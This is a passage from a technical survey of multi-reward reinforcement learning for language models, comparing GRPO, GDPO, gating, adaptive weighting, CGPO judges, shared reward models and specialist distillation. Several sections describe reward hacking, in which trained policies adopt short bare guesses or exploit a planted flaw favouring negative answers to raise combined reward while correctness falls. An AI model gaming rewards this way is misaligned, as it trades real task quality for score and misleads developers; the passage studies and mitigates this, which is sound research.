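A run without division by the standard deviation got the format right 0% of the time. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, but this difference in scale doesn't seem to explain the failure on its own, because ordinary GRPO had the same imbalance within each group and mostly learned the format. One possible reason is that when all the answers to a prompt earned the same correctness reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation made the remaining differences in format count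 as much as differences in correctness usually do.

On mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult competition.

| Model | Accuracy: start | GRPO | GDPO | Too long: start | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
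| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model. Even so, training did not make any model more accurate on AIME, and the Qwen model lost seven points. Both rewards were pass/fail, so the loss can't be due to one reward having a much wider range than the other. Within about 100 steps, the policies were earning nearly the full length reward, while their correctness dropped.

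Some evidence on learned Bradley–Terry rewards comes from image generation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a learned preference score with a 0-or-1 checklist of whether the image matches the prompt. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both.

### Why the easier reward can win

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that adding rewards can cause hacking even if each reward is valid. They apply Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy to the policy that training aims for. Under this definition, multi-reward hacking occurs if every policy that maximises the combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward.

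Their theorem concerns a simple model with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity, each worth 0 or 1. The policy chooses between three kinds of answer:

- A useless answer earns nothing.
- A shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one with probability $\eta$.
- A serious attempt earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$ and nothing with probability $1-\rho$.

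With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the shortcut receives an average total reward of 1.10 and the serious attempt 1.01, although the serious attempt is correct 91% of the time and the shortcut 10%. Li and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, the expected GRPO updates lead to the shortcut from any starting point. This holds for any combined reward that is symmetric in the two rewards, never falls when either rises, and is higher for one success than for none.

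The model is restrictive because it has no KL penalty and the policy can't learn a fourth kind of answer that is reliably both short and correct. Whether choosing the shortcut counts as hacking depends on what the developers want. If the true reward is a weighted sum, the shortcut is hacking only when $\rho w_P>w_A$, where $w_P$ and $w_A$ are the true weights on the primary and auxiliary rewards. Developers who valued brevity as much as correctness would be getting the behavior they wanted. Otherwise, the problem is the same as for the robot that earned equal rewards for every clean room.

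The experiments used programmed checks to score answers to math problems. One auxiliary reward favored answers under 200 tokens, and the other was a planted flaw that rewarded negative final answers. The table gives the share of held-out problems solved within four attempts.

| Training | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
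| Equal sum | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Auxiliary reward only if correct | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

Both Qwen models learned to give a bare guess about nine tokens long when trained on an equally weighted sum of correctness and brevity rewards. MO-GRPO, which equalises the reward scales, did no better because it doesn't make correctness any easier to achieve. The brevity target was harsh, though, since the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 310 tokens when trained only on correctness.

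A small weight on the auxiliary reward worked in only one of the four cases. When all the sampled answers to a hard problem are wrong, GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight, so a short wrong answer gets the same advantage as it would with a weight of 1.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure in two stages. First, because different combinations of rewards can add up to the same total, the policy improves whichever reward is easiest. Then its answers rarely earn the harder reward, which leaves few good examples to reinforce. In the paper's GRPO run with equal rewards for accuracy, format and length, the average total rose from 1.45 to 1.97 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%.

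Normalisation helped more in this study than in Li and colleagues' experiments. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after GRPO and 52.5% after GDPO. Answers could run to 3,000 tokens, so it was probably easier to answer correctly within the length limit. PPO with a plain sum of the rewards reached 54.3%, which suggests that much of the drop in accuracy is specific to GRPO.

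### Making one reward depend on another

The bottom row of Li and colleagues' table is their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating. With a primary reward $R_P$ and an auxiliary reward $R_A$, the policy receives

$$R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a correct answer receives 0.5, or 1 if it is also short, and a wrong answer receives 0 regardless of length. Compared with training on correctness alone, this reward shortened the larger model's answers by 44% and lowered accuracy by about five points. Rewarding only answers that were both short and correct failed (21.9% on the larger model), because a correct answer of normal length then received no more than a wrong one.

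Li and colleagues choose the primary reward automatically by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least per token. This method always selected correctness, but they acknowledge that small movement doesn't guarantee a good reward. Developers will usually know which goal comes first.

Liu and colleagues got a similar benefit from giving the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its starting level, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

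Gating is harder with learned rewards because their zero level is arbitrary. Suppose failing answers earn zero and passing answers earn their test reward plus helpfulness. If the helpfulness scores in the earlier group of four were all six points lower, the two passing answers would total −4 and −2, and the policy would learn to fail the tests. A calibrated reward between 0 and 1 would avoid this.

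Yuan and colleagues instead change the weights during training. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, gives reward $k$ a weight proportional to the product of three factors, which are larger when its average is low, its scores are volatile or it has stopped improving. The factor for a low average is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_k)}\big),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the reward's recent average and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of those averages. If accuracy averages 0.3 and format and length both average 0.9, this factor alone would set the weights to about 2.32, 0.34 and 0.34. A correct answer that breaks both rules then earns 2.32, and a wrong one that obeys them earns 0.68, compared with 1 and 2 under equal weights.

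With this method, GRPO reached 60.7% accuracy, up from 37.5%, though correct formatting fell from 94% to 70%. A fixed weighting of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 reached only 45.9%. That weighting was mild, because the same two answers would still tie at 1.5, and stronger fixed weights might have done better. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) makes a related change to GDPO by adding a factor to each reward based on how close that reward is to saturation.

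The adaptive method also slightly outperformed equal weights when the rewards were learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence (79.5 against 78.9 for one model and 81.6 against 81.0 for the other). The same reward model supplied the training and test scores, so this doesn't show that hacking decreased. The weights also depend on the average level of each reward, so Yuan and colleagues require rewards that are already on comparable scales. Arbitrary offsets in raw learned scores would distort the weights, just as they would distort sampling under a rule that favours low-scoring tasks.

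### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, avoid adding rewards together during training. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy on answers that do badly on any of them. All the policies share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix. To choose each token, PRISM multiplies the positive policies' logits (the scores that the model converts into token probabilities) by chosen weights, adds them, and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's logits.

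On helpfulness and safety, where reward models supplied the feedback, PRISM averaged 3.41 on one set of prompts, compared with 3.26 for the best alternative. Its lead was smaller on two other sets. On science questions, its lead over the best alternative ranged from 17.8 points on one small model to 0.6 on another. Much of the 17.8-point lead came from formatting. On the harder of the two science benchmarks, 81% of that model's answers had the right format with PRISM, compared with 26% with GDPO, while accuracy was 33% with PRISM and 28% with GDPO.

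The rewards are only partly separated. Liang and colleagues show that, if every policy were trained perfectly, the mixture would equal the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards, with an added penalty for failing any of them. Separation still helps in practice because each reward gets its own updates and developers can change the balance after training. However, three rewards require four copies of the computation for every token.

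### Equal influence is also a choice

Developers sometimes give a reward a wider range because they care about it more. Normalising removes these deliberate differences in scale along with the accidental ones. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be wrong when one reward concerns safety and another style, or when one reward model is less reliable. Developers who want unequal weights then have to set them by hand after normalising, because normalising cancels any weight applied earlier.

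Even then, a reward's weight doesn't fix how much each point of that reward counts. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect multiplies each raw reward by $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, where $w_k$ is the reward's weight and $\sigma_k(x)$ is its standard deviation across answers to prompt $x$. A point of safety therefore counts more on prompts where safety scores hardly vary. Correlated rewards also reinforce each other, so if two reward models both favour long answers, length counts roughly twice.

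Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove this double counting by decorrelating the rewards before adding them, but this can train the policy to lower one of the rewards. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the second reward once the correlation between the two exceeds 0.55. In a run with two nearly identical rewards, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool calling with three or four rewards, the method reached a higher training reward than GDPO but didn't improve held-out accuracy.

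*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the developers' weighted total of the rewards and changes only the divisor GRPO applies to it, using correlations between rewards in place of covariances. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with seven programmed coding rewards solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. All answers to a prompt share the same divisor, so their order still depends on the rewards' raw scales. The method therefore suits rewards with meaningful units, such as the share of tests passed, better than scores from a learned reward model.

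The weights can be hard to choose when one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight on length barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

When a pass/fail test is combined with one other normalised reward of weight 1, a test weight above $\sqrt{G/2}$ guarantees that every passing answer in a group of $G$ outranks every failing one. This threshold is 1.41 for the group of four above and 2.83 for a group of 16. If no answer passes, the other reward alone decides the order. GDPO keeps that reward's smaller weight relative to other prompts in the batch, whereas GRPO would scale it up to full size.

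## Do tasks need separate reward models, judges or training runs?

When a program can check a task's answers, the task usually needs a judge (a rule or model that decides whether an answer meets a stated requirement) as well as a reward model. The case for giving each task its own reward model is weaker, because few experiments have compared separate reward models with a shared one. Separate training runs can match one run that mixes the tasks, but they cost more, and differences in reward scale can return when developers combine the resulting models.

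### How CGPO separates the tasks

Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a method from Xu and colleagues, gives a learned reward only if the answer passes a check, like the gated rewards for short, correct answers. In CGPO, however, both the check and the reward depend on the task.

Before training, developers sort the prompts into tasks that don't overlap, either while collecting the data or by having a language model classify each prompt. They give each task a reward model, a set of judges, a KL limit and a number of answers to sample per prompt. Each training step then goes as follows:

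1. The policy writes several answers to prompts from every task.
2. The task's judges check each answer.
3. An answer that passes every check earns its calibrated reward, the estimated chance of beating a baseline answer. If any judge objects, the reward is zero.
4. The reward shrinks as the answer approaches the task's KL limit.
5. The algorithm computes a gradient $g_t$ for each task $t$, multiplies it by a preset weight $\rho_t$, and adds the results: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_t\rho_t\,g_t$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

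In the earlier mathematics example, calibration gave a wrong answer a reward of 0.54 and the right one 0.50. With a judge that checks the final answer, the wrong answer gets 0 and the right one still gets 0.50, so the policy learns to prefer the right answer.

The size of this correction depends on the baseline. If passing answers have an 80% chance of beating it, failing a check lowers the reward by 0.8. If the baseline is an expert answer that passing answers beat only 10% of the time, failing lowers the reward by 0.1, and the judge has much less influence on the update.

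The experiments covered five tasks and used three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and engagement (how likely users are to respond favourably). The judges included unit tests for code, answer checks for mathematics, rules for precise instructions such as "answer in two paragraphs", and language models that checked for factual errors, unsafe answers and needless refusals.

Xu and colleagues call their problem "extreme multi-objective optimization". "Extreme" refers to the large number of goals, some of which conflict, not to extreme reward scores.

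They argue that handling each task independently avoids compromises between conflicting goals. This stops a response to a mathematics prompt from earning points for harmlessness. But the tasks still share the policy's parameters, and adding their weighted gradients amounts to maximising a weighted sum of their objectives.

The conflict remained in the safety results. With the policy-gradient version of CGPO, needless refusals fell from 16% to 4%, but unsafe answers rose from 3% to 5%. Another version, which trains on pairs of passing and failing answers, cut unsafe answers to 1% but raised needless refusals to 24%. Both versions used the same reward models and judges.

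### What the judges contributed

In the most informative experiment, Xu and colleagues removed all the judges and kept everything else, including calibrated rewards and separate KL limits. Coding without worked examples collapsed again after about 180 steps. Scores in mathematics and in coding with worked examples still rose, but by less than with judges.

This suggests that the reward lacked information about whether the code would pass its tests, and rescaling the helpfulness score could not have added it.

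The experiment doesn't fully separate information from scale, because the judges also widen the spread of rewards. Suppose calibrated rewards on a coding task average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If half the answers fail their tests, regardless of score, setting their rewards to zero raises the standard deviation to about 0.26. Coding then has a more accurate reward and more influence on the policy. But larger updates from the original reward would only have pushed the policy faster towards the answers that reward scored highly. The formatting collapse under GRPO in *RLAR* also supports the information explanation.

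Much of what the policy learned from the coding judge was probably how to present its code. The full method raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 15% to 76% when the prompt had no examples, but only from 70% to 71% when it had four, which already show the expected form. The judge's unit tests also closely resemble the benchmark's, so these gains are weak evidence of how well judges work for qualities that are harder to check. Xu and colleagues did not remove the factuality or refusal judges one at a time.

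Judges can also have exploitable flaws, as the weak verifiers in the GLM vision experiment did. A run with one reward model for all five tasks and the full set of judges would best show whether separate reward models are necessary, but that comparison is missing.

### The case for one reward model

CGPO itself uses one helpfulness reward model to score chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Xu and colleagues shared the model because they had observed that these tasks were positively correlated. They expected one model trained on all the data to outperform separate models, but they report no test of this.

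Zeng and colleagues found that mixing datasets made a 7-billion-parameter reward model slightly more accurate but less well calibrated. The poorer calibration is tolerable if the training algorithm normalises the scores for each prompt, because the policy then depends much less on their scale.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, combined a shared reward model with this kind of normalisation. About 40% of their data was general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. They used the Bradley–Terry loss for preference pairs and a different loss for answers with a known correct or incorrect label $z$:

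$$-\big[z\log R+(1-z)\log(1-R)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the predicted probability that the answer is correct. If the model computes $R$ by applying the logistic function to its score, the loss is lowest at a score of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the actual chance that such an answer is correct. A score of zero then means a 50% chance of being correct, so the offset is no longer arbitrary on mathematics and coding prompts. The offset remains arbitrary on chat prompts, but normalising within each prompt removes it.

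With a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four answers per prompt, PPO raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7% to 52.3%. The coding score rose from 21% to 24%, with no sign of a collapse. This fits the idea that a shared reward model can work if its training data shows which code is correct, though the policy, data and tests all differed from those Xu and colleagues used.

However, sharing a network did not transfer every kind of supervision between tasks. When Hou and colleagues added labels for the individual steps of a solution, the reward model improved on the targeted task but generalised poorly to others. They recommend collecting such labels for every task that matters. They did not train separate reward models for comparison.

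*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence for sharing, although its reward model shares a network between kinds of label rather than between tasks. The model has one body and two output layers, one that learns from preference pairs and one that predicts ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

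| Base model and preference pairs | Output layer | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Preferences | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Preferences | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Attributes | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Attributes | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | Attributes | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | Attributes | 66.0% | 79.9% |

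The preference layer improved in all four RewardBench categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), but it still chose correctly on fewer than half of the hard chat pairs. A 7-billion-parameter version with learned weights on the attributes scored 89.0%, compared with 88.8% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same 20,000 rated answers.

Part of these gains may come from extra data, since the joint model learned from both datasets and each separate model learned from only one. For one set of reinforcement learning tests, Zhang and colleagues removed this advantage by keeping only rated answers that also appeared in the preference data. They then compared the joint model with two separately trained models whose scores they averaged. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

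Averaging the separate models worked fairly well in PPO. When the researchers used the average to pick the best of many answers, it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weaker. The joint model did better than the separate pair in both tests. Its preference layer alone did about as well as both layers together, so the attribute ratings had evidently improved the shared body of the network.

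A general reward can also improve several tasks by correcting faults they share. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes training a compact language model with one reward model for overall quality, which penalises repetition, malformed output and answers that never finish. This improved mathematics, coding and agentic work as well as instruction following. Such faults spoil an answer on any task, so a shared reward model can discourage them without special knowledge of each task.

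*Skill-RM* (2026) uses one reward model across tasks, but the model selects which evidence to use for each input, such as a verifier, a reference answer or a checklist. The shared model therefore doesn't have to judge every task from the answer's text alone, but it can also fail by selecting the wrong evidence.

Large recent runs commonly train on all tasks together but keep the sources of reward separate. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines verifiable rewards with RLHF in one stage and sends each sample to the verifier or reward model for its environment. A run like this needs a way to balance the different reward scales.

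### Training a specialist for each task

Developers can train a specialist model for each task and combine the specialists afterwards, which avoids adding the tasks' gradients together. *To Mix or To Merge* compares this approach with mixed training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using GRPO and verifiable rewards in five domains.

The researchers combined the specialists in two ways. Weight merging combines the changes that each specialist's training made to the starting model's weights. Multi-teacher distillation trains a single student model. The student writes an answer to each prompt, and the specialist for that prompt's domain acts as the teacher, giving a probability for each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

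The table gives one benchmark for each domain and the average over all nine benchmarks. The specialist column uses the specialist trained for that domain.

| Benchmark | Start | Specialist | Best weight merge | Distilled | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
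| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 54.8 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Average of nine | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

On average, all three combined models did slightly better than the specialists did in their own domains. The merging method mattered a lot, though, since simply averaging the specialists' weights gave only 53.7.

Mixed training took about 10,050 GPU hours, compared with 17,230 for the specialists and distillation combined. Much of the difference came from the number of training steps, which was 1,000 for the mixed run and 2,000 across the specialists. When the specialists were also limited to 1,000 steps in total, or 200 each, mixed training scored 4.15 points higher on average. The domains showed little sign of interfering with each other.

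However, when each model judged its own solutions after reading the full reasoning, the mixed model did much worse than the others. It averaged 58.1, compared with 83.3 for the starting model, 82.3 for the merged model and 81.0 for the distilled model. When the models saw only the final answer, the mixed model scored 73.9, slightly above the starting model's 71.8. The low score with full reasoning is a reason for caution if developers plan to use the trained model as a judge, though it comes from a single mixed run.

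Training on a mixture of tasks can also harm a task the mixture leaves out. Li, Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with programmed rewards in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025). Training on mathematics and logic puzzles cut its average coding score from 67.5% to 44.9%. Adding coding data prevented this drop and gave the best overall average of any mixture, 56.6%. However, the model trained on all three scored 49.7% on puzzles, compared with 62.0% for a model trained on puzzles alone.

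Reports disagree about how much training on one task harms performance on others. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes severe regressions on other benchmarks after training on a single environment with verifiable rewards, and stable gains from training on all environments at once. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), reinforcement learning on one task raised accuracy on that task by 6.8% on average and on untrained tasks by 2.3%. So a developer can't assume that performance on a task left out of training will hold up, or that it will fall.

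### Training tasks in sequence

Another option is to train a single model on one task at a time. Each batch then contains only one task, so differences in reward scale can't make one task outweigh another within a batch, but later stages can undo what the model learned in earlier ones.

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. They used GRPO with a separate reward function for each domain, including a language-model judge for creative writing. The mathematics score reached 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. A short return to mathematics training recovered most of the loss.

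| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Questions | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists, each on its own domain | 66.8 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 67.3 |
| All four domains mixed | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 65.6 |
| In sequence | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 | 64.2 |
| In sequence, then all four again | 63.5 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 86.1 | 65.8 |
| In sequence, then mathematics again | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |

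Each result comes from one run, so differences of less than a point between the repaired and mixed models mean little. The nine-point drop in mathematics and its recovery are much larger, and a Phi model showed a smaller version of the same pattern.

The gradients gave no warning of this damage. During mixed training, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost at right angles over the whole model. Ding and colleagues explain how harm is still possible by writing the change in the mathematics loss $L$, after later training moves the weights by $\delta$, as

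$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)=\nabla L(\theta)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\bar H\,\delta,$$

where $\bar H$ is an average of the loss's curvature along the way. Once the model has learned mathematics, the gradient $\nabla L$ is small, so the first term may be too. The second term can still be large if $\delta$ points in a direction where the loss curves steeply.

One experiment tested whether the damage was concentrated in particular weights by undoing the question-answering stage's changes to about a tenth of the network. It targeted parts that both tasks used and that stage had changed in a conflicting direction. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy in mathematics without any training, and question answering fell by only 0.13 points.

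*GLM-5* (2026) reports a similar cumulative loss of skills in a large model trained through several stages of reinforcement learning. The developers add a final distillation stage that uses the last checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers. This restores lost skills without new rewards, but only those the checkpoints already had.

### How scale returns when specialists become teachers

Several other recent models are distilled from specialists. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialists with supervised learning and verifiable rewards, then distilling them into one model. *MOPD* (2026) describes the general method, which routes each prompt to the teacher for its domain.

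Distillation doesn't necessarily remove differences in reward scale. In *GLM-5*, the advantage of each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose the student starts as the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and each teacher is the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for its task's reward under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Summed over a whole answer, the advantage is then

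$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x),$$

by the earlier formula for $\pi^*$. The offset cancels against the normalising constant $Z(x)$, but the reward scale survives. With $\beta=1$, teachers for tasks A and B would give signals with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the same as the original rewards. Training the specialists with GRPO would reduce this difference, but teachers can also differ because one trained for longer or moved further from the starting model.

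To address this problem, *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) rescales these log-ratios in each domain so that their spread is closer to that of the whole batch, and limits how much any domain can change. *Open-MOPD* (2026) identifies other causes of imbalance, such as domains with longer answers, which contribute more tokens to each update.

The imbalance should be less harmful in distillation than with a learned reward, because a task's training signal shrinks as the student comes to match its teacher. Distillation also doesn't reward the student for taking an exploit further than its teacher did, though the student will copy exploits the teacher learned.

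Separate runs help limit reward hacking because each can stop at a different time. In ByteDance's mixed run, performance began to decline on tasks with learned preferences while it was still improving on tasks with verifiers. With specialists, developers could use a checkpoint of the creative-writing teacher from before its decline and let the coding teacher train to the end. They would still need a measure of quality other than the reward to find the right checkpoint.

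Hosting many teachers takes a lot of computing resources. One setup for Solar Open 2 kept them in ordinary memory and swapped them onto the processors at every step, so the student had to wait for each teacher's calculations. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges the specialists' weights before distilling from them, to give the student a better start. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids gradient updates by solving for the merged weights one layer at a time, using each specialist's answers to a few hundred problems. Merging weights this way requires specialists with the same architecture, normally trained from the same starting model.

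### What each option needs

The final policy is a single model in every case, so users never have to say which task they want. The extra requirements apply to training.

| Option | Task labels | Reference answers or tests | Computing cost | Prompts that fit no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | None | None | Lowest | Get a score of uncertain reliability |
| A reward model for each task | For every prompt | None, but each task needs preference data | Several reward models to train and host | Need a default reward model |
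| Judges beside a reward model | For prompts with a task-specific judge | For most correctness checks | Tests or extra models to run on every answer | Rely on the learned score |
| Specialists, then distillation | For every prompt | Depends on the rewards | 71% more than mixed training in *To Mix or To Merge* | Have no matching teacher |
| Tasks in sequence | For every prompt | Depends on the rewards | A repair stage may be necessary | Depend on what later stages preserve |

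Mislabeling a prompt's task can do more harm when each task has its own reward. In CGPO, if the classifier labels a request for help with a crime as general chat, the helpfulness model scores the answers, and the judge that checks for needless refusals may give a correct refusal a score of zero. A fixed mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards would still give safety some weight.

Many prompts also belong to more than one task. For example, a user might ask for a corrected script and a beginner's explanation of the error. If the prompt is labeled as coding, unit tests check the script but there may be nothing to reward the explanation, while a chat label rewards the explanation but may leave the script untested. Developers can use the judges from both tasks for such a prompt, as long as their requirements are compatible.

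For prompts that no precise judge covers, developers can use a general reward model with a strict KL limit, as Xu and colleagues do for general chat. The policy then improves less on those prompts, but it also can't exploit the reward model as much.
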